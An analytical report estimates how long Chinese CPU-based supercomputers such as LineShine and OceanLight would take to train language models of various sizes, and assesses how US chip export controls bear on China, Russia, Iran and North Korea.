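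DeepSeek published the figures needed to calculate how much computation it used to train DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI gives a similar figure, 1.6 × 10^25, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

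The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has also grown, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, a Tennessee site owned by SpaceX (which now includes xAI), at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. LineShine's 16-bit peak equals that of about 11,000 H100s. In practice, D2AR ran at the speed of about 3,900 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation.

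At the same 40 percent, Colossus 2 could complete Grok 4's training in 13 days. However, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that companies don't necessarily devote a whole site to one run.

### Training time at measured speeds

Training time is the number of operations divided by the sustained speed. The table uses BaGuaLu's speed for OceanLight and D2AR's for LineShine. Nobody has reported training a language model on all of Fugaku, so its column assumes 25 percent of the FP32 peak, the fraction the Fugaku-LLM team reached in September 2023. It also assumes that using more nodes would not lower this fraction.

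| Training run | Operations | Fugaku, 0.27 exaFLOP/s | OceanLight, 1.00 exaFLOP/s | LineShine, 1.54 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 | 142 days | 38 days | 25 days |
| GPT-4 (approximate) | 2 × 10^25 | 2.4 years | 231 days | 150 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 59 years | 16 years | 10 years |
| Large 2026 model (rough guess) | 10^27 | 118 years | 32 years | 21 years |

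The Fugaku-LLM team made a similar calculation in 2023. In its MEXT slides, the team estimated that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10^25 operations, which would take all of Fugaku 328 days at theoretical peak. The team multiplied this by four to allow for real performance, which gives 3.6 years. It estimated 90 days for OpenAI's 25,000 GPUs, including an allowance of only a factor of two.

The DeepSeek-V3 row is the most encouraging for CPUs. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. That is about 54 days at an average of 0.7 exaFLOP/s, less than half of D2AR's speed. LineShine therefore has enough raw speed to train a model that was close to the frontier at the end of 2024.

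### When a run is too long to be worth starting

A ten-year run would make little sense even if the machine lasted that long, because a developer who started later with better methods could finish first. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile for this reason.

Starting a training run earlier allows more computing but commits the developer to older algorithms and chips, which limits how long a run is worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold per year, meaning that the same result takes a third of the operations a year later. Chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 per year, for a combined factor of 4.05. If a developer starts training T years before the model is needed, the value of the run is proportional to T × 4.05^(−T). This is highest when T is 1/ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's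 median estimate.

An existing supercomputer's hardware does not improve, so the best length for a training run depends only on progress in algorithms, which is threefold a year. That length is 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. In that time, LineShine could do 4.4 × 10^25 operations at D2AR's speed, about twice GPT-4's training compute but an eleventh of Grok 4's.

### Higher utilisation and more machines

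Better software would shorten the run. The next table assumes 40 percent utilisation, which is normal for large GPU runs. For Fugaku, this is again 40 percent of the FP32 peak.

| | Fugaku, 0.43 exaFLOP/s | OceanLight, 2.1 exaFLOP/s | LineShine, 3.9 exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 89 days | 18 days | 10 days |
| GPT-4 (approximate) | 1.5 years | 109 days | 59 days |
| Grok 4 | 37 years | 7.5 years | 4.0 years |
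| Large 2026 model (rough guess) | 74 years | 15 years | 8 years |
| Machines needed for Grok 4 in nine months | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| The same at the speeds in the first table | 79 | 22 | 14 |

These times are optimistic. D2AR would have to run 2.5 times as fast to reach 40 percent, and even its tuned software reached only about 21 percent on a single node. Using all 22,680 nodes that *CerebroSim* lists for LineShine instead of D2AR's 20,480 would shorten the times by at most another 10 percent.

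At 40 percent utilisation, LineShine could do about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 11 months. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If LineShine were much better tuned and did nothing else for those 11 months, it could therefore train one model at a scale first reached in early 2025.

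Even combined, the three existing machines would take 5.6 years to train Grok 4 at the speeds in the first table, or 2.4 years at 40 percent utilisation.

LineShine and OceanLight would also have to exchange gradients over long distances. For most of its training, DeepSeek-V3 used batches of about 63 million tokens, which the two machines together could process in 5.5 seconds. Its 16-bit gradients take up 1.3 TB, so to exchange them after every step without slowing down, each machine would have to send about 2 terabits per second to the other. Developers can reduce this traffic by letting each machine take many steps between exchanges, but this can make learning less efficient.

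A government could instead build several copies of LineShine in one place. Fourteen of them would draw over 500 MW. That is about half the power of the largest AI data centre, in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI estimates at 1,037 MW.

### What could make training faster

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to match an older model. Grok 4 is 1.4 years old, so at a threefold improvement per year, a model of the same quality would now take about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. LineShine could perform these in 2.2 years at D2AR's speed. Epoch AI's range for the rate of progress, twofold to sixfold per year, gives training times from almost four years down to ten months.

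Grok 4 may also be a poor guide to how much computing a good model needs. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. As algorithms improve, a supercomputer of fixed size can reach a given level of ability faster each year. But frontier developers also benefit from better algorithms and keep increasing their training compute, so the supercomputer still falls further behind the newest models.

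Sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, reduce computation even more. If every token used all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, pretraining would require 6 × 10^25 operations and take LineShine almost 15 months. The 25 days in the table already account for this reduction.

The table also assumes that LineShine could train a mixture of experts as fast as D2AR, which is a dense model. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, using vectors of 7,168 numbers. Sending those vectors to the experts and back in BF16, in both the forward and backward passes, moves up to 27 MB per token. With a batch of 63 million tokens, each LineShine node would send about 82 GB per step. This would take 0.4 seconds at the node's rated network speed, or one to two seconds if the experts were spread over the whole machine and the traffic had to cross the narrower upper levels of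 the network.

At D2AR's speed, the whole step would take nine seconds, so LineShine's network looks fast enough at its rated speed. But real exchanges can be much slower, and D2AR lost far more time per step on the full machine than the rated speed would explain. OceanLight's time in the table is more realistic in this respect because BaGuaLu was a mixture of experts.

Lower precision might also speed up training. Zhang and colleagues put the LX2's 8-bit peak at four times its 16-bit peak, but the 8-bit figure applies only to integers. Even if training with integers worked, it would not be four times as fast. If matrix multiplication took 60 percent of each step and became four times as fast, the whole step would be only 1.8 times as fast.

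### Batch size

D2AR reached its speed with a batch of 252 million tokens, four times DeepSeek-V3's. The difference in batch size matters less for a large language model than for a small one. With DeepSeek-V3's batch, each LineShine node would process about 3,100 tokens per step instead of 12,300, but each token would require nearly six times as much arithmetic as in D2AR, so each node would do about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per step.

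Batch size would be a bigger problem if the run were split across several machines. With the same batch, fourteen LineShines would have only about 220 tokens per node. A larger model would probably train well with a larger batch, but not necessarily one 14 times as large. If the batch were too large, the model would learn less from each token and the run would need more operations than the table assumes.

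### How long the published runs lasted

The published training runs on these machines were much shorter than any run in the tables. The D2AR lengths below come from the time per step, and the Fugaku-LLM length is the earlier estimate.

| Run | Share of the machine's nodes | Length | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2AR, speed test | 90% of LineShine | 20 steps, about 2 minutes | 2 × 10^20 |
| D2AR, test of learning | 90% of LineShine | 50 steps, about 5 minutes | 5 × 10^20 |
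| Interatomic potentials | 90% of LineShine | 1,000 steps, about 2.5 hours | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| BaGuaLu | about 90% of OceanLight | not published | not published |
| Fugaku-LLM | 8.7% of Fugaku | about two weeks | 3.0 × 10^22 |

Fugaku-LLM did the most arithmetic of the runs with known totals, but less than 1 percent of DeepSeek-V3's. It is also the only run in the table known to have lasted more than a few hours, and it used less than a tenth of Fugaku. At 63 million tokens per step, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take about 235,000 steps, 235 times as many as in the longest published run that used most of LineShine.

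Long runs bring problems that short tests rarely show. Some faulty processors return wrong numbers without crashing, which can damage a model before anyone notices. The loss can also jump suddenly after weeks of normal training, which may force engineers to return to an earlier version of the model. Software can be another weakness, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese AI chips as bug-prone and unstable. LineShine's Arm processors can use more standard software, but nobody has published evidence that it runs reliably for weeks on the whole machine.

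### What hardware failures would cost

In ordinary training, all nodes have to finish a step before the next one begins, so a single failed node can stop the whole run. Engineers regularly save the parameters and optimiser data in a checkpoint and restart from the latest one after a failure. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training because it had automated most of the recovery.

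No comparable figures are available for LineShine. If an LX2 caused interruptions as rarely as one of Meta's GPUs did, 40,960 of them would cause one every 1.2 hours. The time lost depends on how long it takes to save a checkpoint (C), how often the program saves one (T), how long a restart takes (R), and the average time between failures (M):

share of time lost ≈ C/T + (T/2 + R)/M

The T/2 term is the average time lost per failure, because a failure destroys all the work since the last checkpoint, which averages half an interval. The loss is smallest when T is √(2CM). The table uses assumed times of one minute to save a checkpoint and 24 minutes to restart, the latter being the start-up time of the interatomic-potential program on LineShine.

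| Average time between failures | Best time between checkpoints | Time lost | Length of the 25-day DeepSeek-V3 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 12 minutes | 49% | 48 days |
| 6 hours | 27 minutes | 14% | 29 days |
| 24 hours | 54 minutes | 5% | 26 days |

The top row is probably too pessimistic. LineShine's HPL run took four and a half hours, and such a run normally has to start again if a node fails. The chance of finishing would be about 2 percent if a node failed every 1.2 hours on average, and close to half if one failed every six hours. The centre may have needed several attempts, so the completed run is weak evidence, but it makes a loss of half the time unlikely.

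Restart time matters most when failures are frequent. Cutting it from 24 minutes to two would reduce the loss in the top row from 49 percent to about 19 percent. Engineers could get much of this benefit by keeping spare nodes ready and not reloading the program on nodes that still work.

### Sharing the machine

A national supercomputer has many other users. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* lists ocean science, drug discovery, engineering and brain science among the fields that LineShine already supports. The 25-day estimate applies only if all of these users stop work while a single model trains.

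*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that pretraining Lucie, a 7-billion-parameter model from a French project, took about three months on the shared supercomputer Jean Zay. It used 574,564 GPU-hours, roughly 5 percent of what the machine's H100 section provides in a year. Over the three months, that averages about 260 of the section's 1,456 GPUs, or 18 percent.

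Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 18 percent of LineShine would take about four and a half months and use 7 percent of the machine's annual capacity, not much more than Lucie's share of Jean Zay. Training a model the size of GPT-4 would use 41 percent, which would be much harder to justify to the other users.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and use

The times in the tables cover only the final, successful run. Developers first train many smaller models to compare designs and data, and some larger runs fail. In the Transformer article, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says developers want to be sure their algorithms are right before committing to a large run. If experiments and failed runs took twice as much computing as the final run, a DeepSeek-V3 project would occupy LineShine for 75 days instead of 25.

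After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful answers more likely. A forum discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that for some of the largest models of late 2025 this stage was as big as pretraining. The evidence is informal, but a stage of that size would double the total number of operations.

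A training stage in which the model writes its own attempts could more than double the time, because it has to write them one token at a time, and memory bandwidth usually limits that work. Processing many attempts together helps, but D2AR's 1.54 exaFLOP/s is probably still too high an estimate for this stage.

Running the finished model for users also takes processors, which are then unavailable for training the next one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. A government trying to keep up with such a company would need far more computing capacity than a single training run requires.

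## Does this route help states under chip sanctions?

CPU-based supercomputers give China a useful supplement to its other chips, but they offer Russia, Iran and North Korea almost nothing. LineShine contains no imported accelerators and could train good language models below the frontier. However, a CPU with matrix engines and HBM, such as the LX2, needs much the same factories and memory as an AI accelerator. Countries without an advanced chip factory can't make either, and any country that can make an LX2 can also make accelerators, which train models faster.

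### How the United States came to restrict these machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. Suppliers need a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover. In February 2015, BIS added China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers. BIS explained in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) that it believed the machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities".

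Tianhe-2 was then the fastest supercomputer in the world. NUDT later replaced the machine's Intel accelerators with its own, and in 2016 Sunway TaihuLight took first place with a Chinese processor. China had been designing Sunway processors for years by then, so the listing may have sped up the work but did not start it.

In 2019, BIS added the computer maker Sugon, three related chip companies and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology to its Entity List. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names Sugon, Jiangnan and NUDT as the leaders of China's exascale work and states that a military research institute owns Jiangnan. In April 2021, BIS added seven more organisations: four supercomputing centres, including those in Wuxi and Shenzhen, and three chip designers, two of them connected with Sunway. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives "Shenzhen Cloud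 Computing Center" as another name for the Shenzhen centre. The organisations behind LineShine were therefore under sanctions two years before they began developing it.

The Entity List covers only the organisations on it, but in October 2022 BIS added a rule for any supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square and three metres high. About 830 LineShine nodes, which fill fewer than four of the machine's cabinets, reach the FP64 threshold.

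Suppliers need a licence for many kinds of parts if they know the parts will go into such a machine, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. The rule also covers many foreign-made parts if their makers used certain American technology or equipment. A similar provision applies to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, including the Shenzhen and Wuxi centres and Sunway's chip designers. A foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) in Taiwan or South Korea would therefore need American permission to make processors for them.

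In December 2024, BIS added controls on the supplies for making chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricts sales of HBM to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The package also covers 24 more types of chip-making equipment and three types of software, and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

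These controls can apply to CPUs too. BIS rates processors by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The strictest controls on AI chips start at a TPP of 4,800. An H100 scores about 15,800. The LX2 scores about 3,800 in 16-bit arithmetic and, if Lockwood's figure for its integer speed is right, about 7,700 in 8-bit.

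### The rules in late 2026

The US both loosened and tightened its chip controls in 2026. In January, BIS began reviewing licence applications for certain AI chips case by case instead of presuming refusal (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change covers NVIDIA's H200, whose peak 16-bit performance equals the H100's and is four times the LX2's. The Federal Register notice (2026) caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to American customers. It also keeps the restrictions on particular buyers and uses, so the change does little to help China's supercomputing centres.

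In November, BIS tightened the rules on renting. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence.

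The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, these would take four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, compared with 25 days for LineShine at D2AR's speed. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could still rent less than the threshold at each of several unlinked data centres. That would be awkward for one large training run but fine for experiments.

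The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It limits how foundries can show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip, which makes it harder for a Chinese CPU designer to use a foreign foundry.

### Who makes the processors

Neither chip's manufacturer is public. The table shows what is known and what outsiders have inferred.

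| | SW26010-Pro (OceanLight) | LX2 (LineShine) |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Sunway's chip designers | not disclosed; probably Huawei, with the Shenzhen centre |
| Foundry | not disclosed; probably SMIC | not disclosed; probably SMIC |
| Process | probably 14-nanometre | probably 7-nanometre-class |
| Memory | DDR4 | HBM and DDR5 |
| Instruction set | Sunway's own | Armv9 |
| Network | Sunway's own | LingQi |
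| Design software | not disclosed | not disclosed |

The Next Platform's article on OceanLight reports that the machine's SW26010-Pro processor was made on a 14-nanometre process. SMIC, China's largest foundry, already had a 14-nanometre process when OceanLight appeared.

There is fairly good evidence that Huawei designed the LX2. Morgan reports that Huawei worked on it, and LineShine's users have Huawei's mathematics library. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says that the research firm Jon Peddie Research also attributes the chip to Huawei, and that the project's pilot phase reportedly ran on servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors.

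The evidence about which foundry made the LX2 is weaker. Tom's Hardware suggests SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process only by elimination, because TSMC is not allowed to make such a chip for these customers and China cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. This reasoning is not conclusive, since until 2024 TSMC made large numbers of dies that ended up in Huawei's Ascend AI chips despite the controls. To settle the question, someone would have to open an LX2 and examine it under a microscope.

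### What a domestic CPU still needs

Huang Xiaohui, deputy director of the Shenzhen centre, said in April that LineShine had achieved full independence from hardware to core software, as Ling reported in *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine* (2026). Popa (2026), in *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, calls the machine a direct answer to export controls. These descriptions are plausible for the finished parts, but they do not show that China could make those parts without foreign equipment. BIS presumes that every integrated circuit has passed through at least one American tool, because it considers such tools so common in chip factories.

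Advanced fabrication is the hardest requirement to replace. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, a factory has to use older lithography several times to print one fine layer, and each extra step can ruin a chip. Even the older machines come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands and need spare parts and maintenance. Chinese companies are developing their own equipment, but replacing a whole production line is much harder than replacing one processor.

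HBM is also hard to obtain, because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all of it. If LineShine's HBM is Chinese, as Matsuoka says, that is an achievement, even for an old type. OceanLight avoided the problem by using only ordinary memory. A state that cannot get HBM can still build a CPU-based supercomputer, but each of OceanLight's SW26010-Pro processors has less than a tenth of the memory bandwidth of LineShine's LX2.

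Chip designers also need software to lay out billions of transistors and check the design for errors. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Germany's Siemens dominate this market. The 2024 rule clarifies that a licence key falls under the same controls as the program it unlocks, so a Chinese company cannot freely renew restricted software it already has. In 2025 the US government stopped sales of design software to China for several weeks during a trade dispute. Chinese suppliers cover parts of the process, but their tools are weakest for the most advanced chips.

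The instruction set is a smaller problem because it is a specification, which nobody can disable. The LX2 uses Armv9, which belongs to the British company Arm, under terms that are not public. If Arm withdrew a licence, existing chips and programs would still work, although selling new chips abroad could become legally risky. Sunway avoided this dependence by using its own instruction set, but gave up much of the standard software that LineShine can run. Future machines could also use RISC-V, an instruction set open to anyone.

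China has made clear progress on network chips. TaihuLight's network used chips from Mellanox, which NVIDIA later bought. LineShine's LingQi network is a Chinese design, although its chips must also be made by a foundry, which the centre has not named.

### What the route offers China

The best argument for this route is that LineShine already exists, so training a language model on it would take machine time and programmers but no new chips or export licence. At D2AR's speed, LineShine could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, but it would be far too slow for the largest training runs of 2025 and 2026.

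The government could probably reserve the time on LineShine. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that the machine's developers used no public funding, but it is in a national centre, and BIS treats its builder and the centre as the same organisation.

Supply is also more predictable than with imported chips. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with earlier controls, and in July it agreed to allow them again. LineShine's owners do not have to plan around such changes, at least until they need replacement parts or a bigger machine.

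LineShine serves science as well as AI, which Huang presents as a deliberate part of the design. Ascend chips are made for low-precision arithmetic and are a poor substitute for the LX2 in FP64 simulations, including those for the weapons research that led to the first sanctions. China therefore has reasons to build CPU-based machines even if they never train a language model, and any AI training they do in spare hours is an added benefit.

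LineShine also benefits China politically, because first place on the TOP500 is good publicity for Chinese chips. China had stopped submitting its fastest machines to the list around 2021, and Dongarra has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to. According to Tom's Hardware, Addison Snell of the research firm Intersect360 told Reuters that China's decision to publish LineShine's speed surprised him more than the speed itself.

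### The same factories could make Ascend chips

If China wanted more training capacity, it would have to decide which chips to make with its limited supply of advanced wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) and HBM. The table compares the LX2 with Huawei's Ascend 910C. The assumed utilisation for the Ascend is 30 percent, which Huawei reported in 2025 for training a 718-billion-parameter mixture of experts on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

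| | LX2 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Large dies per processor | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit peak, teraFLOP/s | 240 | about 780 |
| HBM, GB | 32 | 128 |
| Training speed, teraFLOP/s | 38 (D2AR) | 234 |
| Training speed per GB of HBM | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| The same if both chips reached 30% | 2.3 | 1.8 |

If wafers are the bottleneck, the Ascend is a much better choice. Each 910C would train about six times as fast as an LX2, or three times as fast if programmers also got the LX2 to 30 percent. Choosing the Ascend on this basis assumes the two chips use similar amounts of silicon. The LX2's die size is not public, but its dies would have to be far smaller than the Ascend's to reverse the result.

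If HBM is the bottleneck, the choice is closer. The Ascend currently trains about 1.5 times as fast per gigabyte of HBM, but the LX2 would be slightly ahead if both chips reached 30 percent. However, the LX2's reliance on DDR memory may make 30 percent hard to reach.

SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that HBM would limit Ascend production more than wafers would. It estimated that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Ling cites LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, as saying that the machine has about 47,000 LX2s. The HBM in those chips would be enough for fewer than 12,000 910Cs, less than 5 percent of SemiAnalysis's estimate for CXMT.

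LineShine probably took only a small share of China's wafers too. If each die measures 600 square millimetres, about 90 fit on a wafer, and if between a third and a half of them work, the machine's 94,000 dies would have taken roughly 2,100 to 3,100 wafers. Outside estimates put China's capacity for 7-nanometre-class chips at tens of thousands of wafers a month, so LineShine would have used perhaps a week's production.

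One such machine therefore reduces China's Ascend production only slightly, but building a fleet of them for training would be a poor investment. Training Grok 4 in nine months at D2AR's speed would take 14 LineShines, which contain about 660,000 LX2s in total. About 110,000 Ascend 910Cs would do the same work at the assumed utilisation and use much less electricity.

The Ascend's software is less mature than NVIDIA's. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to NVIDIA for training after persistent technical problems. But Huawei has many engineers working on that software and many customers testing it, while the LX2 has a few research teams at one supercomputing centre.

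### What Chinese developers train on in 2026

Chinese developers use several kinds of hardware, and CPU-based supercomputers make up a negligible part of the total. Companies rarely say exactly what they used for a given model, so outsiders cannot calculate a reliable share for each kind.

Huawei's Ascend is China's main domestic AI accelerator. The best-documented large training run on Ascend chips produced Huawei's Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters. Huawei trained it in 2025 on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips. This took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, over three times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and some 360 times as many as Fugaku-LLM's. LineShine would need 80 days for the same work at D2AR's speed. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator trained on Ascend chips. Another team has used them to post-train DeepSeek's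 1.6-trillion-parameter model. Cambricon, Hygon and other Chinese companies also make accelerators.

Legally imported NVIDIA chips are a second source. Developers still have H800s and H20s from earlier years, and the January 2026 rule made it possible to import H200s. American approval does not guarantee a sale, though. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some NVIDIA chips that the United States allowed, partly to protect demand for domestic ones.

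Chinese companies also rent GPUs abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among those training models in Southeast Asian data centres. This was usually legal, because the rules restricted who could receive chips more than who could use them remotely. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they need licences to supply advanced chips to foreign branches of Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop much of the renting, but it is too recent to have shown results.

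Smuggled chips are another source. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined peak 16-bit performance would equal that of about 13 LineShines. US agencies have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large buyer of NVIDIA chips, since 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion of chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Members of Congress are now asking whether officials mishandled that investigation, EconoTimes reports in *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

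With these alternatives, a Chinese company has little reason to move its training to LineShine. That would change if the United States closed the foreign channels and Ascend production fell short. Even then, LineShine would add only as much peak 16-bit performance as about 14,000 Ascend 910Cs, and its training speed would match that of far fewer.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

These three states face stricter controls than China and have much less industry of their own. The table lists the largest machine each has made public, though secret ones may exist.

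| | Own processors | Access to foundries | Largest publicly known machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | LX2, Sunway, Ascend and others | domestic, probably to 7-nanometre class | LineShine, 2,198 petaFLOP/s |
| Russia | Elbrus, Baikal | lost TSMC in 2022; domestic plants are generations behind | Chervonenkis, 21.5 petaFLOP/s |
| Iran | none known that suit a modern supercomputer | no advanced plant | Simorgh, about 0.56 petaFLOP/s |
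| North Korea | none known that suit a modern supercomputer | no advanced plant | none |

Russia has experienced chip designers. The Elbrus-16C has 16 Russian-designed cores and a peak of about 1.5 teraFLOP/s in FP32, and the Baikal-S has 48 Arm cores. Both depended on TSMC's 16-nanometre process, and TSMC stopped supplying Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia itself can mass-produce chips only on much older processes of about 90 nanometres, with some work at 65. In 2022 the government planned to reach 28 nanometres by 2030, which would still be less advanced than the process probably used for OceanLight's chips in 2021.

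Even with access to TSMC, Russia's CPUs would be a poor basis for AI training. An LX2 is about 80 times as fast as an Elbrus-16C in FP32. Russia's largest publicly ranked supercomputer, the internet company Yandex's Chervonenkis, contains 1,592 NVIDIA A100s from before the invasion. Matching Chervonenkis's 16-bit peak would take over 330,000 Elbrus-16Cs.

Those imported GPUs are enough to train substantial models. In 2022 Yandex released YaLM 100B, a 100-billion-parameter model trained for 65 days on 800 A100s. The state-owned bank Sber has also trained large models. To expand this capacity, Russia can realistically import more GPUs, rent computing or use Chinese accelerators. However, China has little reason to export many of its best chips while its own developers are short of them.

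Iran's position is much weaker. Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran opened its Simorgh supercomputer in 2021, with a reported speed of 0.56 petaFLOP/s and plans to expand it. A single server with eight H100s has about the same FP64 speed and would be far faster at AI training. Long-standing US sanctions already restricted nearly all computer exports to Iran, and the 2022 rule explicitly applies its controls on AI chips to Iran and North Korea. Iran would still have to import the CPUs for a CPU-based supercomputer.

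North Korea has no supercomputer in any public ranking and no known factory for modern processors. A 2017 United Nations resolution bans other countries from selling it machinery and electrical equipment, including computers. North Korean researchers publish work on AI, and the country's hackers have used foreign commercial chatbots, but neither activity requires a machine like LineShine.

### Models below the frontier

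Models much smaller than frontier models can do some of what a state might want from AI, such as translating intercepted messages, sorting documents, helping write software or answering citizens' questions in line with official policy. BIS justified its 2024 controls partly by citing the rapid review of large volumes of information and the use of face and voice recognition against minorities and dissidents. Several of these uses need only modest models and little training.

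The next table shows how long some smaller jobs would take. It uses D2AR's speed for LineShine and assumes 40 percent utilisation for the GPUs.

| Job | Operations | LineShine | Chervonenkis | One server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 30-billion-parameter model with 1 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^20 | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 16 hours |
| Training a model like Fugaku-LLM | 3.0 × 10^22 | 5 hours | 1.7 days | 110 days |
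| Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^24 | 8 days | 63 days | 11 years |
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 | 25 days | 190 days | 33 years |

LineShine is most valuable to China in the middle of this range. It could train a specialised model of 30 billion parameters in about a week, without taking accelerators away from companies that compete at the frontier. A military or intelligence agency might also prefer a state-controlled machine to a commercial cloud. Fugaku-LLM showed that a CPU-based machine can produce a finished model of moderate size, so this use depends on less optimistic assumptions about LineShine than a months-long run would.

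Weaker states such as Iran or North Korea would gain more from a few servers and a downloaded model than from any CPU-based supercomputer they could build. DeepSeek and other developers publish their models' parameters, so a government can download a capable model and adapt it with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. Export controls on large numbers of chips do little to prevent this.
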